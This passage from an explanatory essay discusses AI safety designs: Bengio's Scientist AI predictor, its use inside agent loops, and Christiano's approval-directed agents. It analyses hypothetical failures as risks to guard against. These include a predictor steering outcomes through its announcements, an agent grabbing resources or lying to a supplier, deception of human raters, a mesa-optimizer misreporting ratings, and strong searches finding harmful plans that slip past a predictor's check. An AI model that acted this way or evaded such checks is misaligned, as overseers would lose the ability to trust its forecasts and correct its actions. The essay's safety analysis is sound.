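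The 2025 proposal avoids this by asking how likely a shortage would be if nobody saw the answer. The answer, 10%, is well defined but less useful to builders who will read it. In the 2026 version, the Predictor calculates what would follow from each possible announcement, and the scaffold chooses between 10% and 90% using written rules that it must follow and people can inspect. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) notes that this moves the problem of several consistent answers from the Predictor to the scaffold.

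Consequence-invariant training is supposed to stop the Predictor from favoring one answer for its effects. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a number that moves one step up or down each turn, where announcing a 75% chance of a move up makes that the actual chance. A predictor that wanted the number to reach 5 could push it up from both −3 and 3. Consequence invariance rules this out because it treats up and down symmetrically, so a predictor that pushes the number up from −3 must push it down from 3. But a predictor that always pushes toward 0 satisfies the requirement, so the symmetry excludes many targets but not all.

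### Choosing what to find out next

A scientist also decides which experiments to run, and that looks like acting. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes a separate generator that favors experiments expected to reduce uncertainty about the theories. The expected gain from an experiment is

H(T) − Σ P(o) · H(T | o), summed over the possible results o,

where H measures uncertainty in bits. After the first oak board fails, the two theories are equally likely, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. Testing a second board would remove about 0.4 bits on average. If sawing a board open always shows whether the batch is rotten, it removes the whole bit. Sawing open every board in the yard also removes exactly 1 bit, so a score that counts only information gives no reason to spare the timber.

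A system that chose such experiments and ran them itself would be an agent with a narrow aim. In the proposal, people run the experiments, and a second copy of Scientist AI screens out dangerous ones. The time span also matters, because a generator that scores only the next experiment gains nothing by acquiring a laboratory, but one that maximized information over ten years might benefit from one.

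The system must also choose what to compute next. For instance, the Explainer might propose a proof sketch, and the Predictor then evaluates each step. This choice is a kind of action inside the computer, but it gives the system no incentive to influence anything outside as long as training scores the proposals only by how well they help explain the fixed data.

### A predictor inside a loop

The 2025 proposal warns that users could, deliberately or by accident, make the predictor part of a composite agent by repeatedly asking it which action would achieve a goal and taking the actions it suggests.

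Bengio now wants to build such agents. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he describes using the Predictor to estimate how likely each action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, then choosing what to do based on those estimates. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a scaffold that proposes installing a software patch and a Predictor that forecasts the consequences.

A strong search for actions can also find the Predictor's mistakes. If the Predictor wrongly clears one harmful plan in 1,000 and the search considers 5,000 harmful plans, about five will pass, and one of them may have the best score. Bengio proposes having the Predictor estimate the uncertainty in each of its answers. If the limit is a 1% risk of harm, a plan with an estimated risk between 0.3% and 0.7% passes, while one with a range of 0.1% to 20% does not. This helps only if the Predictor doesn't underestimate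 its uncertainty about the unusual plans that a strong search tends to find.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) states that the safety case doesn't cover agents built on the Predictor, and that LawZero is now researching such agents. *AI Safety* recommends combining the Predictor with partly independent checks, so that a harmful plan has to get past more than one check.

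### Choosing actions by approval

Paul Christiano, who proposed iterated amplification, also proposed approval-directed agents. Such an agent doesn't rank actions by the outcomes it expects. It estimates how highly an overseer would rate each action after thinking about it carefully, and takes the action with the highest expected rating:

choose the action a that maximizes E[rating of a by the overseer].

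Suppose the oak for the stairs is missing again. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Action | Chance of finishing the stairs on time | Predicted rating out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Redesign the stairs in pine and ask the client | 80% | 8 |
| Take the boards meant for the kitchen floor | 95% | 2 |
| Tell the yard that a routine order is an emergency | 90% | 3 |

An agent that cares only about finishing the stairs takes the kitchen boards, but an approval-directed agent redesigns the stairs to avoid using those boards, because its overseer also cares about the kitchen.

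An approval-directed agent uses a prediction of how its overseer would rate an action before the agent takes it. Deceiving the overseer afterward doesn't raise that rating, and an overseer who understood the plan to deceive would rate it low. Training that instead rewards an agent whenever a person likes the result can reward deception because, as Bengio notes, people who rate results can be deceived or flattered.

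The overseer has to understand the plan. If the proposed action is to run a program with 10,000 lines of code, even a careful person may miss what it does. AI assistants would help the overseer, but they would need to be trustworthy too.

An approval-directed agent can also persist without having the stairs as a goal. If one timber yard has no pine, the overseer would approve of calling another, so the agent calls it. If the client decides on a bungalow, which needs no stairs, the predicted rating for ordering timber drops at once. The foresight comes from the overseer, who approves of actions partly because of what they lead to.

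In principle, the agent's internal parts don't need goals. One part can suggest actions, another can predict their ratings, and a simple rule can pick the action with the highest predicted rating. The agent could also choose its internal steps by approval, such as by asking whether the overseer would want it to search for cheaper designs next. But the rule for choosing actions doesn't determine what training produces inside the network that predicts the ratings. If that network contained a mesa-optimizer, it could misreport the ratings to get the actions it favored.

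Relying on approval may also make an agent less capable. AlphaGo became stronger than any human player, so a human overseer judging its moves one at a time would sometimes have rejected the best one. The overseer could instead approve of playing whatever move a search recommends. The agent would then depend on a search that optimizes very hard for winning at Go, but that search could return a move and stop.
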